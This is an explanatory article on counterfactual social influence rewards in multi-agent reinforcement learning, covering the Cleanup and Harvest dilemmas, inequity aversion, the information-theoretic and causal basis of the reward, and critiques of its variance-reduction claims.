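# Counterfactual social influence rewards in sequential social dilemmas

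## What is a sequential social dilemma, and why is cooperation hard to learn in one?

A counterfactual social influence reward is a training signal for groups of artificial agents that learn by trial and error. It gives an agent extra reward when its action changes what another agent does, compared with what the other agent would have done on average if the first had acted differently. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed the reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it in Cleanup and Harvest, two grid games in which ordinary learning agents do badly. Both games are sequential social dilemmas, meaning that they run over many steps and that selfish play benefits each agent in the short run but leaves the group worse off.

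### How the agents learn

The agents in these experiments use reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a single number. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The result is a policy, which gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in a given situation.

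An agent is trained to maximize the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Jaques and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth.

Two features of the set-up make learning harder. First, each agent sees only a window of the map around itself (partial observation), so an agent at the river may not know whether apples have grown in the field. Second, the agents learn independently. Each has its own neural network and its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, the same action in the same place can earn a high reward early in training and a low one later.

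Two learning algorithms, A3C and PPO, recur in this literature. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward and runs many copies of the agent in parallel to stabilize training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which removes the incentive to change the policy by more than a small amount in any one update.

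### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to games played over time

The textbook model of a social dilemma is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

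These four payoffs have standard names: R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to defect alone (4) and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0). A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives for defecting, greed or fear. Greed means T > R, so exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Fear means P > S, so if the other player defects, it is better to defect as well. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

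Leibo and colleagues argued that such tables leave out much of what matters in real dilemmas. Real cooperation takes time, can be partial, and is a property of a whole course of behaviour rather than a single act. People also see some of what others are starting to do before they commit themselves, and they decide with incomplete information about the world and each other.

Their definition therefore starts from a Markov game, in which the players' joint actions move the world from one state to the next. It adds two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. Researchers pair policies from these sets and average their long-run payoffs to get R, P, S and T. If those values satisfy the inequalities above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Sorting the policies takes some judgement, because cooperativeness comes in degrees. In their game Gathering,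 two players collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam. Leibo and colleagues sorted policies for this game by how often they used the beam.

Modeling the dilemma as a sequence of actions changes the predictions. Gathering and the hunting game Wolfpack can both reduce to the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. Defecting is the harder skill in Gathering, where it requires aiming a beam at a moving rival, but cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, where agents must hunt together. An agent in a sequential dilemma has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, and the payoff table doesn't show how difficult that is.

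### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Both games put five agents on a two-dimensional grid. The playable area is 25 by 18 squares in Cleanup and 38 by 16 in Harvest, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, according to *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018). Agents move, turn and fire beams. An agent gets a reward of +1 for each apple it collects. Firing a fining beam reduces the agent's own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a shot that misses as carrying no penalty. Nobody receives the 50, so each successful fine lowers the group's total reward by 51.

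Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone has to give up reward to provide something everyone shares. Apples grow in a field, but only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. On each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. No apples grow at that level, and each episode begins there. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it earns no reward for cleaning and cannot pick apples while it is at the river.

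Apple growth falls linearly as the river goes from clean to saturated with waste, so a river with 20% waste gives half the maximum rate. The supplement of Hughes and colleagues gives the spawning probability as 0.125 times the river's saturation, which, taken literally, would make apples grow faster in a dirtier river. In their main text, waste slows apple growth, as it does in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), which builds on the open-source version of the game.

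Harvest is a commons game in which the apples are there from the start and players are tempted to take too many. An apple regrows on an empty spot with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares, counting horizontal and vertical steps. Hughes and colleagues give these probabilities in the second column below, and the third column is calculated from them.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
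|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Picking an apple from a dense cluster does little harm, but picking the last apple in a patch stops apples from growing back there for the rest of the episode. A sustainable group harvests the dense areas first and leaves the apples that link one patch to the next.

Later versions of the games use different numbers, so raw scores from different versions are not directly comparable. For example, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation, sets the probability of an apple regrowing in Harvest at 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one, which makes over-picking more harmful.

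### Reading a Schelling diagram

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with five players, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows x, the number of *other* players who cooperate. The line C(x) shows what a player earns by cooperating, and the line D(x) shows what the player earns by defecting.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the diagram has only two positions. At x = 0, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. At x = 1, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4. The defection line is above the cooperation line at both positions, so a selfish player always defects. But both lines slope upward, and each player earns more from mutual cooperation at the right end (3) than from mutual defection at the left end (1).

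With five players, x runs from 0 to 4, and the same conditions define a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than mutual defection, C(4) > D(0), and a higher payoff than being the only cooperator, C(4) > C(0). D(x) must also exceed C(x) when x is small (fear), when x is large (greed), or both.

At the left end of the diagram for Cleanup, none of the other four agents cleans. If the fifth stays in the field too, the river remains saturated and everybody earns nothing. Further to the right, apples appear, and an agent that waits in the field collects more of them than one that spends its time at the river, so the motive for defecting there is greed. In the SocialJax version, Guo and colleagues found that apples need at least three cleaners to grow, so free-riding is rewarded only once several others are cleaning. Fear may be absent. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and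 colleagues, 2026), which extends both games with hidden rules, found that a lone cooperator earned more than a member of an all-defecting group, because apples grow only if somebody cleans.

The results for Harvest are less consistent. In OpenSocialJax, defectors earned more reward than cooperators however many others cooperated. In the open-field map of SocialJax, cooperating earned more once all the others cooperated, although a single defector could severely harm the group by taking the last apples in each patch. The two versions have different rules, and the results also depend on how each study chose its cooperators and defectors. Hughes and colleagues created free-riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking in sparse areas. SocialJax used agents trained on the group's reward as cooperators and agents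 trained on their own reward as defectors. OpenSocialJax used copies of a language model that were told which role to play. All three procedures confirm that there is a dilemma, but none covers every way of cooperating.

### Why selfish learners fail

Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles. The first is collective action. An agent that picks an apple too early keeps the whole apple, while all five agents share the loss of regrowth. If only one agent holds back, it gains little, since the others will probably take the apples it leaves.

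The second is temporal credit assignment, which means connecting an action with consequences that arrive much later. The agent gets the apple at once, but the bare patch matters hundreds of steps later, after many other events, and the discount factor shrinks its weight to almost nothing. In Cleanup the order is reversed. An agent immediately loses time by walking to the river, and the resulting apples grow later and somewhere else, where another agent may get to them first.

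Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) reported this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, using an early form of Harvest. A single agent, alone on a small map, learned to harvest sustainably, so the algorithm can learn the skill. In groups, the agents were clumsy for about the first 900 episodes, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became efficient pickers and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been acting at random.

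The harvest recovered after about 1,500 episodes because agents learned to use the beam on each other. In that version, a hit removed an agent from play for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the outcome as exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. The fining beam in the influence experiments leaves its target on the map, so it does not directly reduce the number of harvesters.

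The problem persists with newer algorithms. When PPO agents each learned from their own reward, Guo and colleagues recorded a return of 0 in the SocialJax version of Cleanup and 67 in open-field Harvest, where agents that all shared one reward reached 420. But an agent rewarded for the group's total cannot easily tell which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to idle while others work. In Cleanup, agents that pooled only part of their rewards did better than agents that pooled all of them.

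Like agents that learn by trial and error, large language models can fall into the dilemma, even when they can state it in plain words. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues put eight models, among them GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, into teams of five copies for five trials of up to 400 steps each. With nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. Some teams divided the labour sensibly and kept total cleaning up, but in others total cleaning and returns both dropped. In the Harvest variant, every team ate its last apple before the trial was over. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going longest when playing with copies of itself, but gave up restraint when playing with other models. One of its notes reads, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The evidence comes from three random seeds per game, and the hidden rules add a difficulty that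 the original games lack.

### Inequity aversion

If the game's rewards teach agents the wrong behaviour, a designer can add another reward. *Extrinsic* reward comes from the game itself, here mainly from apples. The designer builds an *intrinsic* reward into the agent to encourage behaviour that should be useful across many tasks, such as exploring unfamiliar places.

The intrinsic reward that Hughes and colleagues tried is inequity aversion, which they adapted from a 1999 model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It penalises an agent when its rewards differ from those of others:

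$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is agent i's extrinsic reward on the current step, N is the number of agents, and $e_i$ is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older rewards count less. The formula uses running totals because agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing rewards on a single step would mean little. The α term applies when other agents have higher totals, and the β term applies when agent i has the higher total. Hughes and colleagues liken these terms to envy and guilt.

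The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent's running total is 10 and the other four agents' totals are 2 each. With those weights, the leader loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 on that step, and each of the others loses 5 × 8 / 4 = 10.

The guilt penalty helped in Cleanup, because the quickest way for an agent to shrink it is to clean the river, which makes apples for the others. In groups of five, two agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. The envy penalty helped in Harvest, because agents that had fallen behind learned to fine the over-pickers, and a single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Both penalties arrive at about the time of the offence, which shortens the gap between an action and its consequences. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

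However, fines cancelled out much of what the Harvest groups gained, and in Cleanup the method worked only if most of the group had the guilt penalty, since agents without it could exploit those with it. Every agent also had to see every other agent's running total of rewards. Jaques and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for agents that train independently. Their influence reward uses other agents' actions instead of their rewards.

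### Measuring how much one thing depends on another

To reward influence, a designer has to put a number on how far one agent's action shifts another agent's behaviour. The standard tools come from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{a} p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

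The sum runs over all possible outcomes a and is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a driver stops at half of all traffic lights but at 80% of red ones, the divergence of the distribution at red lights (0.8, 0.2) from the overall one (0.5, 0.5) is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives about 0.22, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

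Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another, averaged over all cases:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \sum_{x} p(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The right-hand form is an average of KL divergences, one for each value of X. If lights are red half the time and the driver stops at 20% of green ones, the KL divergence for green is also 0.19, so the mutual information between light and driver is 0.19. It would be zero for a driver who ignored the lights and about 0.69 for one who always obeyed them. Unlike the KL divergence, mutual information is symmetric, so by itself it does not show whether the light influences the driver or the driver influences the light.

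Empowerment is an intrinsic reward equal to the mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state. It is high when different actions reliably lead to different results, and low when an agent is stuck in a corner where every move ends in the same place. Jaques and colleagues present social influence as a social form of empowerment that uses another agent's next action in place of the future state.

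## How is the influence reward calculated?

The reward for one agent's influence on another depends on two probability distributions over the other agent's next action. The conditional policy gives the probabilities after the action the influencer actually took. The marginal policy gives the probabilities averaged over every action the influencer could have taken. The influence reward is the KL divergence of the conditional policy from the marginal policy.

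### The steps

*Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (2018), an early version of the paper by Jaques and colleagues, sets out the method for two agents, here called k (the influencer) and j (the influencee). In the basic version, k acts first and j sees k's action before choosing its own. A single program trains all the agents and can run any agent's network, which is known as centralised training. At each time step t, the program goes through these steps:

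1. Record the action k took, along with everything else that went into j's decision, namely j's view of the map and the contents of j's memory. The symbol z stands for the view and the memory together.
2. Replace k's action with each of the other actions k could have taken, and leave z as it was. These replacements are the counterfactual actions.
3. Run j's policy network once for each action, real or counterfactual, and note the probabilities it produces. These extra runs have no effect on the game.
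4. Average the resulting distributions, weighting each one by k's probability of taking that action. The average is j's marginal policy.
5. Compute the KL divergence of j's conditional policy from this marginal policy.
6. Repeat for every other influencee and add up the results.

As a formula, with ã for a counterfactual action, the influence reward is

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, z_t^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a} p(\tilde a \mid z_t^j)\,p(a_t^j \mid \tilde a, z_t^j)\Big]$$

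The program then adds it to the reward from the game:

$$r_t^k = \alpha\, e_t^k + \beta\, c_t^k$$

Here e is the extrinsic reward, mostly from apples, and the designer chooses the weights α and β. The learning algorithm treats r like any other reward. Jaques and colleagues raised β gradually to its full value over the first 20 million to 350 million steps, depending on the setting, so influence counted for little while the agents were learning the basics of the game.

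### A worked example

Suppose the influencer moves with probability 0.2 and stays where it is with probability 0.8. The other agent usually goes up after the influencer moves, but rarely after it stays.

| | Other agent goes up | Other agent does something else |
|---|---|---|
| After a move | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After a stay | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Marginal policy | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The bottom row is the weighted average of the two rows above it. For going up, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

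If the influencer moves, the program compares the first row with the bottom row:

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.26} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.74} \approx 1.117 - 0.200 = 0.917$$

If it stays, the comparison is between the second row and the bottom row:

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.26} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.74} \approx -0.096 + 0.176 = 0.081$$

Both results are in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The influencer moves a fifth of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 × 0.917 + 0.8 × 0.081 = 0.248 nats per step.

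The weight β determines how much this influence adds to the agent's reward. In the decentralised experiments, the best values Jaques and colleagues found were 0.620 for Cleanup and 2.521 for Harvest. With those weights, the move in this example would add 0.57 to the agent's reward in Cleanup and 2.31 in Harvest, where an apple is worth 1. An agent that influences several others at once receives the sum of the influence rewards.

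### Why rare actions pay more

The influencee reacts just as decisively when the influencer stays as when it moves, but moving earns the influencer eleven times as much reward. This is because the marginal policy is an average of the influencee's reactions, weighted by how likely the influencer is to take each action. The influencer usually stays, so the influencee's reaction to a stay is already close to that average.

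The reward from each influencee cannot exceed ln(1/p(a)), where p(a) is the probability of the influencer's action. The marginal policy is a sum that includes the conditional policy for that action multiplied by p(a), so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 1/p(a). The maximum reward is 1.61 nats for an action with probability 0.2 and 0.22 nats for one with probability 0.8.

The next table keeps the influencee's reactions the same and changes only how often the influencer moves.

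| Probability of moving | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.689 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.917 | 0.081 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.8 | 0.081 | 0.917 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0 | (never stays) | 0 |

An agent that rarely moves has a reason to move more often, but the extra reward for moving shrinks as it does. When its probability of moving is 0.5, both actions get the same reward and the average reward is highest. A rare action gets no reward unless it affects what the influencee does. If the influencee went up half the time whatever the influencer did, every entry in the table would be zero.

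In the last row, the influencer always moves. With no alternative actions to average over, the marginal policy equals the conditional policy, so the reward is zero. The influencee would still behave very differently if the influencer stayed, so the causal connection is as strong as before. The influence reward therefore measures how far an action shifts the other agent away from its usual reaction to this influencer. An agent that reliably does something useful can score close to zero, even when others have come to depend on it.

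### The link to mutual information

The average in the worked example, 0.248 nats, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. This holds in general. Mutual information averages the logarithm of a ratio, the joint probability of both actions over the product of their separate probabilities. The joint probability equals the probability of k's action times the probability of j's action given k's, so the probability of k's action cancels inside the logarithm. With everything conditioned on the situation z, this leaves

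$$I(A^k; A^j \mid z) = \sum_{a^k} p(a^k \mid z) \underbrace{\sum_{a^j} p(a^j \mid a^k, z)\,\log\frac{p(a^j \mid a^k, z)}{p(a^j \mid z)}}_{\text{influence reward for } a^k}$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence that the influencer, agent k, receives as its reward for action a^k, and the outer sum averages it over k's policy. During training, k samples its actions from that policy, so its average influence reward in a given situation is an estimate of the mutual information.

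In the abstract of the published paper, Jaques and colleagues call the influence reward equivalent to a reward for high mutual information. This equivalence holds only on average, because the influence reward depends on the particular action. If the reward were the mutual information itself, the agent would receive 0.248 for either a move or a stay, and could not tell which of them had affected anybody. Jaques and colleagues chose the KL divergence because it credits the particular action. It also measures influence in one direction, from k to j, whereas mutual information is symmetric.

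They also caution that an agent trained on the reward may not end up maximizing mutual information, because this depends on how learning unfolds. For a single step with a fixed influencee, the two goals do coincide. A small increase in the probability of action a gives more weight to that action's divergence, and it also shifts the marginal policy, which changes all the divergences. Differentiating the formula above shows that the second effect adds up to the same constant for every action:

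$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial p(a \mid z)} = D_{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid a, z)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid z)\big] - 1$$

A constant that is the same for every action does not favour any of them, because their probabilities must sum to 1. The agent can therefore treat the influence reward as an ordinary number and still adjust its policy in the direction that raises mutual information. This argument does not hold exactly when the influencee is also learning, or when the influencer's actions change which situations come up later.

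### Other ways to compare the two policies

The KL divergence averages over everything the influencee might do next. Pointwise mutual information looks only at what it did:

$$\text{pmi}(a^k; a^j \mid z) = \log\frac{p(a^j \mid a^k, z)}{p(a^j \mid z)}$$

In the worked example, the influencer's pointwise reward for moving is ln(0.9/0.26) = 1.24 if the influencee then goes up, and ln(0.1/0.74) = −2.00 if it does something else. The KL divergence is never negative, but the pointwise reward is negative whenever the influencee does something that the influencer's action had made less likely. Averaged over the influencee's possible actions, the pointwise reward equals the KL divergence, so it provides the same incentive with more noise.

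Jaques and colleagues equate this quantity with local information flow, a measure from Lizier and Prokopenko's *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008). Lizier and Prokopenko define it by what happens when an experimenter sets the source to a chosen value, so the two measures agree only if conditioning on z gives the same probabilities as intervening to change k's action. They also warn that averaging the local values over the cases that occur does not generally give the total causal flow.

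The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each policy with the midpoint between them. If p is the conditional policy, q the marginal policy and m = (p + q)/2, then

$$JSD(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

Swapping p and q doesn't change the result, which can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In the example, a move earns 0.231 and a stay earns 0.022. A move also earns more than a stay with the KL divergence, but here both rewards are smaller and their average is no longer the mutual information.

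Jaques and colleagues report that the reward is robust to the choice of measure. They treated the measure as one more setting in a random search and published the winners:

| Experiment | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with centralised training | Jensen–Shannon | Pointwise |
| Messages between agents | KL | KL |
| Model of other agents | KL | KL |

The best agents in the basic experiment did not use the KL formula in either game. The best results came from three different measures, which is some evidence of robustness, but the search varied the learning rate and several other settings at the same time, so it cannot isolate the effect of the measure. In Cleanup, the best setting for the basic agents also rewarded the influencee as well as the influencer. Jaques and colleagues dropped the influencee's reward from the other experiments because it rules out independent training.

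### What makes the calculation causal

Two agents' actions can be correlated without either causing the other. Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish between how much knowing a source helps to predict a destination and how much *changing* the source would change the destination. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule, they measured 0.08 bits of predictive information passing from a cell to its right-hand neighbour, but 0.52 bits of causal flow. In the regular background pattern, a cell's own past already predicted its next state, so its neighbour added almost no predictive information, even though changing the neighbour would have changed the cell.

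To calculate influence, the program sets k's action to one that k did not choose and reruns j's network to measure how j's response changes. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, this intervention is written do(ã). The basic version is designed to meet the conditions under which this calculation is correct.

The calculation must hold fixed everything that affects j's choice except k's current action. This includes j's view of the map and its memory, which a recurrent network called an LSTM carries from one step to the next. Suppose k fined j ten steps ago, and since then k has been chasing j and j has been running away. Their movements are correlated because of this shared history. Fixing j's memory at its actual contents keeps the history the same for every counterfactual action, so any difference in j's probabilities comes only from k's current action.

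In Pearl's terms, z satisfies the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a route between two variables in the causal diagram that starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause, such as one through a shared history that shaped both agents' behaviour. When z blocks every such path, conditioning on k's action gives the same probabilities as intervening on it, so the do notation is unnecessary. Researchers who study people or brains can seldom be sure they have measured every relevant variable, but Jaques and colleagues could be, because they had built j's network and knew all its inputs.

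The other condition is that influencers act before influencees and pass their actions on to them, and no agent can be both. If k's choice depended on j's action and j's on k's within the same step, neither policy could be computed first. With five agents, there can be between one and four influencers. The best basic settings had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

When there are three influencers, the actions of the other two are also inputs to j's policy, so the calculation must fix them along with j's view and memory. Lizier and Prokopenko state the general rule that isolating a direct effect requires fixing all the other direct causes. A later method, *MAGIC* (2026), includes this rule in its definition by fixing the full state of the game and the joint action of all the other agents before substituting a counterfactual action.

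The basic version of the reward captures only j's immediate reaction to seeing what k did. If k cleans the river and j goes to the field 200 steps later because apples have grown, k receives no influence reward for that trip.

### Does influence make learning less noisy?

Jaques and colleagues also argue that the influence reward can reduce the variance of gradient estimates. Learning algorithms such as A3C and PPO adjust a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the network to increase reward. They use a limited sample of play, so the estimate varies between samples, and high variance makes learning slow and unstable. Influence makes agents' actions depend on one another, which Jaques and colleagues say can reduce this variance because the conditional variance of the gradients is less than or equal to the marginal variance.

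The problem they want to solve is real, although the source they cite for it describes it loosely. According to the abstract of *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), gradient variance increases with the number of agents. In the appendix's example, N agents each pick one of two actions at random and receive a reward of 1 only if all of them pick the first. But the variance of one agent's gradient estimate there is 0.5^N − 0.25^N, which falls from 0.19 with two agents to 0.03 with five. Learning still gets harder because the average gradient shrinks faster than the noise, reducing the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.58 to 0.18.

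Other papers better support the claim that variance grows with the number of agents. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derived how much extra variance the other agents' exploration can add and found that it grows linearly. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) also reports linear growth in a controlled congestion game.

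The claim that influence helps is weaker. It appears to rest on the law of total variance. If G is a gradient estimate and X is another agent's action, then

$$\text{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(G \mid X)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid X]\big)$$

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so the *average* conditional variance cannot exceed the total variance, although the variance given a particular action can. Suppose another agent spends 90% of its time at the river, where G is always 0, and 10% in the field, where G is +10 or −10 with equal chance. The total variance is 10, but the variance given that the agent is in the field is 100. The average over both places is 10, so knowing where the agent is does not reduce the variance on average.

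Even the average inequality does not show that an influence reward helps. It compares the same gradient with and without knowledge of the other agent's action, whereas the reward changes what the agents are learning to do. That knowledge also helps only if the learning algorithm uses it in the right way. Kuba and colleagues compared an estimator that scores each joint action of the group with one that scores only the agent's own action and averages over the other agents' actions. Assuming exact scores, the estimator with more information had higher variance, because its scores vary with the other agents' actions. Subtracting a baseline that depends on those actions removes this noise, but the influence reward does not provide such a baseline.

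It also adds a varying quantity of its own:

$$\text{Var}(\alpha e + \beta c) = \alpha^2\,\text{Var}(e) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(c) + 2\alpha\beta\,\text{Cov}(e, c)$$

In the worked example, the influence reward is 0.917 a fifth of the time and 0.081 otherwise, so its variance is 0.11 before multiplying by β². The total variance falls only if influence tends to be high when extrinsic reward is low, strongly enough to outweigh that addition. Jaques and colleagues support their claim with the inequality, not measurements of gradient variance, so lower variance is at most a possible side effect of the reward.

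### A model of other agents

Centralised training is convenient in a simulation, but it requires access to the other agents' networks. Jaques and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which would not have this access. Their decentralised version gives each agent a model of other agents, a second network that predicts what the others will do next. The agent uses these predictions to calculate its own influence. Lowe and colleagues had already trained agents to approximate one another's policies from observed behaviour, but used the predictions to estimate future reward.

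Each agent processes its view of the map with a shared convolutional layer. The network then splits into two branches, each with its own fully connected layers and LSTM. One branch produces the agent's policy. The other receives the actions all the agents just took and produces a probability for each possible next action of every other agent.

The agent trains the second branch by watching what the others do. Its loss is the cross-entropy

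$$L = -\sum_{j \neq k} \log \hat p\,(a_{t+1}^j \mid a_t, s_t^k)$$

where the hat marks a prediction, a_t is the list of all the agents' current actions and s_t^k is agent k's own view. If the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the action that j went on to take, the loss for j is 0.11. If it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training needs no access to the other agents' rewards or networks, only to their visible behaviour.

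The agent then follows the same steps as before, but uses the model's predictions instead of j's real policy. It feeds the model its actual action and then each alternative, and averages the predictions, weighted by its own probability of taking each action. It then computes the KL divergence between the prediction for its actual action and this average.

The reward is now an estimate that depends directly on the quality of the model. Suppose the model in the worked example has learned only part of the pattern and predicts "up" with probability 0.7 after a move and 0.3 after a stay. The reward for moving falls from 0.917 to 0.210. A model can also predict reactions that never happen, and the agent then earns reward for influence it does not have. Jaques and colleagues lengthened training from 300 million to 500 million steps to give the model time to learn. In their best influence agents,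 the prediction loss had a weight of 15.0 in Cleanup and 10.9 in Harvest, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 in agents that had the same model but no influence reward.

Others' reactions to rare actions are especially hard to predict well. Lizier and Prokopenko point out that observation can replace intervention only where every relevant combination of circumstances occurs. An agent that almost never stays still gives its model few examples of how others react when it does. The influence reward can also be highest for rare actions, so the largest rewards may depend on the least reliable predictions.

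#### Influence on the next step

The model predicts j's action at time t + 1, one step after k's, so no agent has to act first and all five can influence one another. The delay also gives k more ways to influence j. Agent j may react to k's action, which it can see, or to a change that the action made to the map. To predict well, the model has to learn something about how the game's state changes and what j remembers.

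The delay brings back the risk of confounding. Suppose apples appear in the field. Agent k heads for them now and agent j heads for them a step later. The state of the map at time t affects k's action, and it also affects j's action by way of the next state:

$$a_t^k \leftarrow s_t \rightarrow s_{t+1} \rightarrow a_{t+1}^j$$

Jaques and colleagues argue that this back-door path is blocked because the next state s_{t+1} and agent j's next memory are colliders. A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path both point into. It blocks association along that path unless the analyst conditions on it or on one of its effects.

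But whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. On the path above, one arrow enters s_{t+1} and another leaves it, so s_{t+1} is not a collider and the path stays open. It is a collider on another path, which runs from k's action into s_{t+1}, back to s_t, and then through j's memory to j's action. That path is blocked unless the calculation conditions on s_{t+1}.

Conditioning on k's own inputs blocks the back-door path, and the early version of the paper also relies on conditioning. Once k's view and memory are fixed, its policy gives a probability for each action, and the program draws one at random. The draw doesn't depend on the apples or the past, so comparing j's reactions to different draws shows the effect of k's action, as in a randomized medical trial. The model of other agents has the inputs to do this approximately, because it receives k's view and its LSTM processes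 the same observations as the policy's LSTM.

#### Whose view counts

Moving the calculation inside the influencer, k, also changes what the probabilities are conditioned on. In the original formula, the weights in the average are conditioned on z, the situation of the influencee, j, so they describe how likely each of k's actions is from j's perspective. In the decentralised version, everything is conditioned on what k can see.

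Suppose that apples are present half the time and only k can see them. Agent k moves whenever there are apples and stays otherwise, and j reacts as in the worked example. From j's view, the two actions are equally likely, so each is informative and earns k a reward of 0.368. From k's view, k's action is certain, so the marginal policy equals the conditional policy and the reward is zero.

An agent that used its movements as a perfectly reliable signal would therefore receive no reward under the decentralised formula. It would have to keep some randomness in its behaviour to receive any, which would make the signal less reliable. The proof that the average reward equals mutual information still holds, but the mutual information is conditional on what the influencer knows. This excludes anything the influencee learns about the influencer's surroundings from an action that is fully predictable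 given that knowledge.

#### Payment only for agents in view

In the decentralised version, agent k earns influence reward only for agents inside its field of view. Predictions about agents k cannot see are likely to be poor, so the restriction keeps k from earning reward based on guesses. In both games, the best settings also restricted the model's training to visible agents. The basic version has no such limit because the training program has access to every agent's policy, wherever that agent is on the map.

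The restriction gives agents a reason to stay close together whether or not this helps the group. In Cleanup, an agent that goes to the river alone cannot earn influence reward while it is there. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this side effect and defend it by arguing that people also seek company. They also mention an earlier experiment by Guckelsberger and colleagues, who designed a video game opponent to maximize the mutual information between its actions and the player's future state. The opponent tended to just stay near the player.

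## Did rewarding influence raise the group's score?

In both Cleanup and Harvest, groups that received the influence reward scored higher than groups of plain A3C agents. Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward. The basic version, which uses centralised training, and the decentralised version, in which agents model one another, reward influence through ordinary actions. The third rewards influence through messages. The score is always collective reward, the sum of the five agents' extrinsic rewards. It includes apples and fines but not the influence reward, so agents cannot raise it merely by influencing one another.

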